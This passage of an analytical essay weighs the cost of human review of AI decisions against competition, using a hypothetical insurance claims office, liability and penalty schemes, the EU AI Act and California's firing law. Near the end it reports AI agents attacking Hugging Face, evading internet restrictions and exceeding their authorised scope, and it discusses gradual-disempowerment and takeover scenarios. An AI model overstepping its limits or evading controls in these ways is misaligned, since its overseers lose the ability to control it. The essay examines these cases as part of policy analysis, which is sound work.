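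Counting the whole wait as a cost also makes some checks look more expensive than they are. A reviewer spends only four minutes on a claim decision, even if an error in it takes a year to come to light. The delay matters if the firm has to set money aside for possible losses, or if nobody can judge the decision sooner. For most claims, a person with the file can judge the decision the same afternoon.

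Catalini and colleagues describe an "augmented economy" in which people can keep a role and verification grows along with AI. They list several ways to get there. Firms could build tools that condense an agent's behaviour into a few signals an expert can read. Trainees could practise on simulated cases, as pilots do, although Catalini and colleagues admit that AI could probably do any task that people can simulate perfectly. Developers could make systems fall back on cautious behaviour when supervision lapses. Governments could fund shared records of AI failures so that each firm doesn't have to discover the same ones.

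They also suggest limiting a firm's AI work according to how much of it the firm verifies. If the firm accepts at most 60 undetected bad jobs, and 10% of its AI jobs are bad, it can run 1,000 jobs when it verifies 40% of them and 2,000 when it verifies 70%. Under such a limit, cheaper checks let the firm run more AI work. Their theory gives good reasons to expect too little checking, but they treat the shortage as fixable by investment.

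### Falling AI prices

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on various tests had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* reported that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or nearly 20-fold a year. Both estimates use list prices and test scores from before the current generation of models, so they don't show whether prices have kept falling at the same rate.

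If the price of the claims office's AI fell at the median rate, it would drop from $0.50 a claim to one cent within a year. Reviewing the riskiest fifth of claims costs $0.60 a claim when averaged over all claims, so the review would go from costing about the same as the AI to costing 60 times as much. A manager might find that ratio hard to defend, even though dropping the review would still cost the firm $0.36 a claim. The break-even rule doesn't depend on the AI's price. The cheaper AI would reduce the office's total cost by the same amount either way, from $2.14 to $1.65 a claim with the review and from $2.50 to $2.01 without it.

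Cheap AI also reduces the role of people indirectly, by making it worthwhile to automate decisions that matter less. Suppose the office also starts using AI to answer a million small enquiries a year, where a wrong answer costs the firm $5. At the same error and catch rates, checking an answer is worth six cents, or about five seconds of a reviewer's time, so nobody checks the answers. People still review 20,000 of the year's 100,000 claims, but the share of all AI decisions that a person sees falls from 20% to 1.8%.

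AI bills don't always shrink when the price of a given ability falls. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the coding agent grew about 20-fold per developer in nine months. When AI is a large part of a firm's costs, a reviewer who keeps an agent from working on a bad plan for three hours also saves the firm money.

### When the AI makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer

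The rival view's best argument is that human review saves less as AI becomes more accurate. Suppose the claims AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. Reviewing the riskiest fifth of claims, which still contain 80% of the errors, would then save the firm only $0.096 a claim instead of $0.96. The review would still cost $0.60, so to break even the reviewer would have to work about six times faster, finishing each risky claim in 38 seconds instead of four minutes while still catching 60% of the errors.

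The firm is right to stop reviewing in this case, because the review costs more than the $0.384 of harm it prevents per claim, even counting the claimants' losses. Some checks can be dropped without a loss to society, and people who want to keep humans involved need to say which ones they would give up.

At this error rate, a human check could become worthwhile again if the risk score were more precise or the stakes were larger. If the riskiest 2% of claims contained 80% of the errors, the office would spend six cents a claim on reviews and save almost ten. But a score that precise is harder to build because there are fewer errors to learn from. Collecting 100 real errors would require reviewing about 50,000 claims, at a cost of $150,000, compared with $15,000 at the old error rate. The stakes could rise because a firm will probably trust a more accurate AI with bigger decisions. If the insurer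 lets it decide claims ten times as large, each error costs the firm $1,000, and the savings from reviewing the riskiest fifth return to $0.96.

As an AI becomes more accurate, even a free human check can also start to do harm. At the old error rate, the reviewer could wrongly overturn about 1.2% of correct decisions before the check added more errors than it removed. At the new rate, the limit is about 0.12%, or one in 830.

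In theory, reviewers can avoid this by objecting less often. The reviewer from the signal detection example, who tries to get as many decisions right as possible, would then catch 13% of the errors and overturn about one correct decision in 9,000. After subtracting the wrongful reversals, that removes only about 0.15 errors per 1,000 claims. Real reviewers don't know the error rate that precisely, and many would object too often or not at all.

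Chess shows how this can happen over time. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match of "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine could matter more than the player's strength. Tyler Cowen, in a 2013 book, presented such teams as a model for future work.

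Chess programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s strong players generally thought that a person who overruled the best programs was more likely to make a move worse than to improve it. In correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and may use computers, most top-level games now end in draws. So people could usefully correct the machine for perhaps 15 or 20 years after it became stronger than the world champion. In the experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled, the combined results for people and AI look much like the later part of that period.

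Chess is unusually favourable to machines, though. The goal is exact, programs can practise against themselves millions of times, and both sides see the whole board. A claims reviewer may know something the AI doesn't, such as what the claimant said on the phone. That advantage lasts only until the AI gets the same information, and an insurer could have an AI make the calls. People will probably keep an advantage longest if they have information that is hard to record, or if their mistakes differ from the AI's, as they did in Shi and colleagues' study.

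People may also keep a role where they don't improve the result. Chess tournaments for people still attract players, sponsors and large audiences, although a phone could beat the winner. Catalini and colleagues expect the same of live theatre and handmade goods, which buyers value because people make them. An insurer's customer may likewise want to explain a loss to a person, but would be paying for company rather than accuracy.

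### Losing influence outside the firm

Time, cost and accuracy put pressure on a single human check in a single firm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the same pressure could act on the economy, culture and governments together, until people can no longer influence what happens to them. This could happen even if nobody seizes power and no AI system is plotting anything.

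Voting and consumer choice help keep institutions serving people, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people matters more, though it is less visible. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay workers, so companies need people as both customers and staff. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and a culture that led its members to ruin would lose the people who carried it on.

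AI could remove that need. If it does most of the work, wages stop being people's main source of income, and companies gain less by making what people want. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens. AI could also produce much of what people read and watch, and so shape what they ask for. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, because companies that grow rich on AI can pay for lobbying and persuasion that help them replace more people.

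Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people can't afford necessities. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Firms that keep human oversight often do so because customers will pay for it or voters have demanded it. If people lose income and political influence, that support weakens, even for a check that has become cheaper. A perfect check also wouldn't prevent those losses. The claims office could have a person confirm every decision at no cost while its former clerks, and their counterparts everywhere else, lost their wages and bargaining power.

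Kulveit and colleagues, however, claim more about firms than they show. They write that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive. That is true of the claims office that reviews every claim, but not of the one that reviews only the riskiest fifth. They don't estimate how many real checks resemble each case or how quickly the process would run.

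### Would the people in charge compete away their own control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, makes the most pointed objection. The critic accepts that most people could lose influence, but doubts that everybody would. If AI takes over all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what their owners want and tell them the truth, those systems would warn the owners that they were about to lose control. Because the owners are few and deal with each other repeatedly, they should be able to agree to stop. The critic therefore expects power to become extremely concentrated, and guesses that this outcome and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as humans losing all control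 despite aligned AI.

On whether people can keep control by owning things, the original paper's team argued in the comments that wealth doesn't protect people's preferences, because culture shapes what they want. Anonymous accounts run by people with very little money already influence what some of the world's richest people believe. The critic answered that people would still own the AI systems producing the culture, and the team replied that the owners would include companies competing to publish whatever attracts the most clicks.

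The second is that formal power can become ceremonial. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how much it collects or what happens to the money. Officials' AI systems might similarly serve the institution rather than whoever is nominally in charge. Another commenter objected that the history of the British monarchy fits a violent takeover better than a gradual one. Parliament's side executed one king and drove out another, and later kings gave way with those examples in mind.

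Leaders who could all gain by cooperating may still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Some might accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and an AI then takes over, and each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest. If the safest AI performs worse than the alternatives, leaders who know how to build it might still choose something else to keep up with their rivals.

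The critic built the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than expected. In that scenario, about 20 companies build advanced AI, hundreds more adapt and sell it, and customers prefer systems that flatter them to systems that warn them. Countries can't verify each other's AI without inspecting its data and code, which they refuse to share for fear of losing an advantage. The critic still thought the scenario was unlikely to be a major danger, partly because companies could keep a truthful system for their own use.

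None of this is based on measurement, and the two sides partly mean different things by "aligned". The critic argues that competition wouldn't push people to give up ownership, because an owner could compete by letting AI make as much money as possible with "0 oversight". If that is right, the owner keeps the profits but the human checks still disappear. The objection is therefore reassuring for people who own AI and decide what it is for, but not for the reviewer or the claimant whose refusal the reviewer might have corrected.

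### Checking the work and choosing the goal

Reviewers in the claims office check whether the AI correctly applied the policy's coverage rules. Somebody also has to decide what the policy should say, whether to pay a customer who was slightly careless, and how many wrongful refusals to accept for each fraud prevented. Catalini and colleagues call settling such conflicts "intent arbitration" and list it among the few roles in which people keep an advantage.

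The arguments from time and cost hardly apply to this kind of decision, because one set of rules covers every claim. If ten people each spent a full day a year settling the rules, at the claims office's rate of $0.75 a minute, it would cost $3,600, or less than four cents for each of 100,000 claims. Even if the AI became a thousand times faster, that day would not become a bottleneck.

Accuracy is harder to judge here than in chess, where the rules fix the goal. An AI could become better than the insurer's managers at predicting which rules claimants would call fair, and managers who ignored its advice might well choose worse ones. The critic of gradual disempowerment argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to a better-informed AI that shared their aims. But even then, the AI would be predicting what people want, so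 people would remain the standard for judging its predictions.

Competition can still select among the goals that people choose. Suppose the managers of a firm that handles claims at $5 each decide to give every doubtful case to the claimant, which costs $0.30 a claim. That is 6% of revenue, and on the earlier assumption about growth it creates a gap of six points a year, the same as keeping a two-minute check. Firms that chose the harsher rule would slowly take over the market. People would have chosen the goal at every firm, but only the profitable goals would last. This is Hendrycks's argument applied to goals instead of machines, and making the human step cheaper would not prevent it, because the expense comes from the goal.

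An owner might avoid this by letting the AI pursue profit now and spending the money on better aims later. The critic suggests something similar, and it might work for an investor who only wants to stay rich. But it fails when earning the profit causes the harm. If an insurer profits by wrongly refusing treatment, giving the money to hospitals ten years later will not undo the harm to the patients who went without.

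People who set goals also need to see what those goals do in practice. A manager who approves a rule against paying for "gradual" damage may have in mind a landlord who ignored a leak for years. The rule may in fact be refusing tenants who couldn't have known about the damage, and the manager will learn this only by reading some of the refusals. If the only account of the cases comes from the AI that applied the rule, the manager's choice is little more than a formality. Choosing goals therefore requires some checking, though much less than ensuring accuracy does. Reading 100 randomly chosen refusals a month, at $3.00 each, would cost the office another $3,600 a year. A firm could easily afford that and stay competitive, but the market wouldn't make it start.

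## Rules that make every competitor keep the check

The claims office could afford to read 100 refusals a month, but it earns nothing by doing so. An ordinary check prevents $4.80 of harm on an average claim, but the firm saves only $1.20 of that, however cheap the check becomes. If a check costs between $1.20 and $4.80, the firm loses money by doing it, so somebody has to make the firm pay for the harm, penalise it for skipping the check, or pay it to keep checking. The same terms have to apply to its rivals, or they can still undercut it.

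### Making the firm pay for the whole loss

Liability is the legal duty to compensate people for harm. If the claims office were liable for the $300 that claimants lose from each error, it would bear the full $400. The check would then save the office the whole $4.80 a claim and cost $3.00, so the office would keep it.

| What people review | Firm's total cost per claim if it bears $100 per error | Firm's total cost per claim if it bears $400 per error |
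|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.50 | $8.50 |
| Every claim | $4.30 | $6.70 |
| The riskiest 20% | $2.14 | $5.26 |

An office that checks every claim used to cost $1.80 more per claim to run than one that checks none. Under full liability it costs $1.80 less, and because its rivals face the same liability, competition pushes them to check claims too. The office also has a reason to review refusals, since a wrongful refusal now costs it as much as an overpayment. A regulator doesn't have to tell the office how to check, and it will probably review the riskiest claims first because that avoids the most compensation per dollar spent on checking.

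Firms will oppose such a law. Even at the office that reviews the riskiest fifth of claims, the cost would rise from $2.14 to $5.26 a claim. The whole increase is compensation for errors that its reviewers miss or never see, and claimants used to bear those losses themselves. Liability also gives firms a reason to pay for research into better checks, which would reduce the compensation they owe.

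Liability works only if people who suffer harm claim compensation. The four-minute check pays for itself once an error costs the firm more than $250 on average. The firm's own loss is $100, so compensation has to average more than $150 per error, and more than half of the wronged claimants must collect their $300. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal one kind of denial. At that rate, the firm would have to pay each successful claimant more than $3,000, ten times the claimant's loss. Class actions help by combining many small claims, and some courts can award punitive damages, but neither firms nor claimants can count on these.

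European law leaves much of this gap open. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised product liability directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the money a customer loses when an insurer wrongly refuses a claim. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw them. A customer who realises that the insurer broke the contract can still sue for that.

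### Insurance for the firm

A firm can't pay more compensation than it is worth, so liability alone does little about rare disasters. Governments require drivers to carry insurance for the same reason. If the claims office had to carry insurance for claimants' losses, its insurer would have the money to pay and a reason to care about the office's errors.

But insurance can also remove the incentive that liability created. If the insurer pays all the compensation and charges every office the same premium, each error again costs the office only $100, and the office drops the check. An insurer that can tell a real check from a sham one can charge offices with a real check $3.60 less per claim, because it expects to pay that much less in compensation. It could test an office's check by planting errors among the claims, for a few hundred dollars per test. The office would have a reason to agree,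 because a good result earns it a discount.

An insurer that can't test the check could make the office pay part of the compensation itself. In the example, the office keeps checking only if it pays more than half. This works without inspection, but it brings back the original problem for losses that would bankrupt the firm.

Catalini and colleagues expect businesses to form around this service, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Firms would sell AI work with a promise to pay if it goes wrong, and investors would value a firm by how much risk it could absorb. Catalini and colleagues also want liability rules that stop reckless firms from outcompeting careful ones. But insurers normally rely on long records of past losses and on accidents happening at different times. New AI systems have no such record, and one bad update to a widely used model could cause errors at every insured office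 at once.

### Penalties and the saving from evasion

Lawmakers can also require the check directly and punish firms that skip it. A firm that cares only about money will obey if the chance of a penalty times the size of the penalty exceeds what it saves by skipping the check. The same condition deters a contractor under random audits, and Gary Becker set out its general form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

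The claims office would probably evade the duty by having reviewers click "approve" after five seconds, for a total of $2.56 a claim. It would save the difference between that and the cost of an honest check. If the regulator detects and punishes 1% of sham reviews, the penalty has to be a hundred times the saving to offset it.

| Minutes per honest check | Saving per claim from a sham review | Penalty needed per sham review |
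|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.74 | $174 |
| 3 | $0.99 | $99 |
| 2 | $0.24 | $24 |
| 1.6 | None | None |

These figures assume that every honest check catches 60% of errors. Cutting the check from four minutes to two reduces the penalty needed to deter faking by 86%. An office with 100,000 claims a year would save $174,000 by faking the four-minute check, so a yearly fine of $500,000 would deter it only if the chance of a fine exceeded 35%. For the two-minute check, a 5% chance would be enough. A regulator with a small staff could enforce the two-minute check but not the four-minute one. Industry also has less reason to oppose the shorter check, since doing it honestly costs a firm $0.30 more per claim than no check, compared with $1.80 more for the four-minute check.

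Technical work that makes checks cheaper also makes legal duties to perform them enforceable. Those duties in turn get firms to adopt checks that still cost slightly more than they save.

How lawmakers word the duty also matters. A rule requiring four minutes of review on every claim would bar firms from reviewing only the riskiest fifth, which catches 48% of all errors at a fifth of the price. If the rule instead required firms to catch at least 45% of errors across all claims, measured with planted errors, they could use either method and would choose the cheaper one. A duty can also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a person, which is how Europe has kept a second pilot in the cockpit.

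### Buyers and agreements between rivals

A large customer can impose a check without any law. Suppose a government agency buys claims handling at $5 a claim and requires the four-minute check in its contract, and the handler has to run one process for all its clients. The handler makes $0.70 a claim with the check and $2.50 without it, but dropping the check loses the agency's business. Keeping the check is more profitable only if the agency accounts for more than 72% of the handler's claims. If a check with the same catch rate took two minutes, the handler would make $2.20 a claim with it, and the agency's share would need to exceed only 12%. A cheaper check therefore lets a much smaller buyer get every claim at the firm checked.

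Rivals could also agree to keep the check. Each would gain by secretly dropping it, so the agreement would need inspections and penalties. It also wouldn't bind new firms that hadn't signed it. Competition authorities would scrutinize any agreement between insurers that raised the price of handling claims.

The American nuclear industry shows that such an agreement can last. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and grade each other's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees (1994) attributed much of the institute's influence to the operators' belief that an accident at one plant would threaten all of them, and to the federal regulator's backing. But unlike AI developers and insurers, most operators at that time were local monopolies with regulated prices, so a plant that spent more on safety didn't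 lose customers to one that spent less.

### The EU's oversight duty and its delay

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where the firm uses it.

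Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or review time, and it generally doesn't require a person to look at each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers who consider this two-person requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities.

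A provider could therefore build a good stop button for an office whose reviewers never use it. A separate article requires the office to assign competent people with the authority to act, and authorities can fine large firms up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking such duties. These rules probably wouldn't apply to the hypothetical claims office, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but not deciding claims.

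No firm has yet had to comply. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in products such as medical devices and toys to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that keeping the old date risked a large increase in the cost of compliance. A delay caused by late standards is weak evidence that competition defeated the rule, although the cost of compliance clearly influenced lawmakers.

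The same regulation weakened a duty that oversight depends on. Firms used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

It also kept an exemption that matters more for competition than the delay. A provider that puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A vendor therefore has a reason to release its product in November 2027, since it can then undercut newcomers that have to pay for oversight features. Frequent updates may end most of these exemptions quickly, but that depends on what regulators count as a significant change.

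### California's law on firing

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law limiting employers' use of software to discipline or dismiss employees. According to the statute in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions from 1 July 2027. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a person to corroborate the decision, and must drop the system's output if that person can't confirm it or finds it misleading. The employee must also get a written notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed the result.

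The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example in which software reports chronic absenteeism from an employee's timecards, but a reviewer checks the personnel file and finds that the employee was on protected leave. The reviewer helps by looking at information the software lacked. The statute doesn't require this, because it lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data the software used, which might have the same gap.

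The penalty is $500 per violation. At the claims office's rate of $0.75 a minute, skipping an honest review that takes an hour saves the employer $45. The penalty then deters an employer that considers only money only if the chance of paying it is above 9%. For a ten-minute review, the figure is 1.5%. If someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the software, which makes a penalty more likely. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. But the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the statute doesn't define "primarily". The statute also gives workers no direct right to sue, though they may try to sue under another state law.

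The law's history partly supports the view that cheaper duties meet less opposition. Newsom vetoed a broader version in October 2025, after business groups objected to the compliance burden, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* (2025). That bill covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, protected contractors as well as employees, and usually required notice before an employer used the software, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). After the veto, its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, promised a new version "without undue burdens on businesses", as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*.

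Both versions required human review of firings. Newsom objected mostly to the notices, which would have applied to "even the most innocuous tools". Firings are rare compared with insurance claims, so reviewing them is cheap. An employer that spent an hour reviewing each of 50 dismissals a year would pay $2,250.

But when legislators cut the cost to employers, they also weakened enforcement, which made a penalty less likely. Early versions of the 2026 bill let workers sue for damages and required the state's Labor Commissioner to enforce the law, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The final version only authorises the commissioner to enforce it.

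### When a cheap check excuses a weak rule

Critics of oversight duties can point to that history. If a human signature costs almost nothing, firms will offer it readily, and lawmakers may accept it in place of a ban, a liability rule or an independent test. The rule would then pass because it is cheap, and achieve little for the same reason. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create "the illusion of human control", because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A firm could even use the reviewer's signature in court as evidence that it took care.

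The claims example supports part of this. Suppose lawmakers choose between a duty to sign every decision and a duty to catch 60% of errors. The signature prevents no harm, but a real check that takes four minutes costs the firm $1.74 more per claim, so every firm will lobby for the signature. If the check takes two minutes, the difference falls to $0.24, and firms still prefer the signature but have much less to gain from lobbying. The real check becomes cheaper for the firm only when it takes less than about 1.7 minutes.

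So the objection is strongest against checks that are cheap because they do nothing, and weaker against methods that lower the cost of finding errors. A rule can separate the two by measuring results. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and a signature alone doesn't meet that definition. They also describe layers of oversight above the person who reviews individual outputs, including developers who watch for declining accuracy and compliance officers who enforce the rules. A regulator that tested what share of errors the checks catch would add such a layer. Where tests show that no affordable check works, the honest choices are to forbid the use or to accept the errors openly.

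### What AI developers gave up and what they stopped

The developers of the most capable AI systems are a test of whether firms keep costly safeguards when no law requires them. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is almost exactly what the competitive-pressure account predicts, because a developer that stops alone loses ground while its rivals go on building the systems it was worried about.

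Later in the year, developers did stop some work. In July OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after another agent evaded restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused further training and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope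 and had been due for release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition always wins, since each company gave up time while rivals were close behind. They are weaker evidence that safeguards will last. Most followed public failures of the companies' own systems, when carrying on threatened the companies as well as outsiders. The break-even rule predicts this response when the firm's own loss rises. The pauses were also short, and several covered only part of the work. Stopping everything for two weeks takes up about 4% of a year. Nobody has yet seen a leading developer make large sacrifices for years to prevent a harm that hasn't happened.

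A pause also differs from the check on an insurance claim because the reviewers' pay is trivial compared with the losses from the delay. Better methods of checking could still help by letting a company find the fault and confirm the repair works in days instead of weeks. But a voluntary pause will always hurt a developer more if its competitors don't pause too. Newsom has ordered officials to explore whether California should require a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, according to the National Law Review's account of the firing law. Such a rule would require every developer it covers to be able to stop its models, but it would also have to specify who decides when to stop them.

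### Rivalry between states

A legislature can impose the same burden on all the firms in its market, but no court or other authority can make both the United States and China comply with a rule. Each government may fear that a check which slows its companies or its army will benefit the other.

The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell their systems in the EU, so they can't undercut European ones there by leaving out oversight. It does less for a European firm competing abroad. If the duty covered claims handling, an office in Dublin that served American insurers would pay for reviewers that an office in Texas wouldn't have to hire. A cheaper check shrinks this disadvantage, and below the break-even cost the disadvantage disappears.

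Governments with no common authority over them have also persuaded each other to accept costs. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside. A group of large economies could similarly refuse AI services from countries that didn't require tested checks, but it would need a way to tell which countries required them.

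That is much harder than counting missiles. Under another 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the gates of a missile factory in each country. Missiles are large and take time to build. An inspector visiting a command centre can't see whether an officer usually studies a target or just presses "approve", and the army could change its practice the day after the visit. Tamper-proof logs and planted test cases might help, but with either one an army would have to let its rival see how it chooses targets.

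Governments tend to leave defence and national security out of these laws. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's law exempts software that employers need in order to meet federal requirements for developing defence, military or space products. The benefit of dropping a check in these fields is often speed, so lowering the price of a reviewer's time changes little. A government might keep a person in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon because a mistake would destroy its own country too. It has much less reason to wait for a person's approval before using a drone swarm or launching a cyberattack, because it may bear little of the harm from a mistake.
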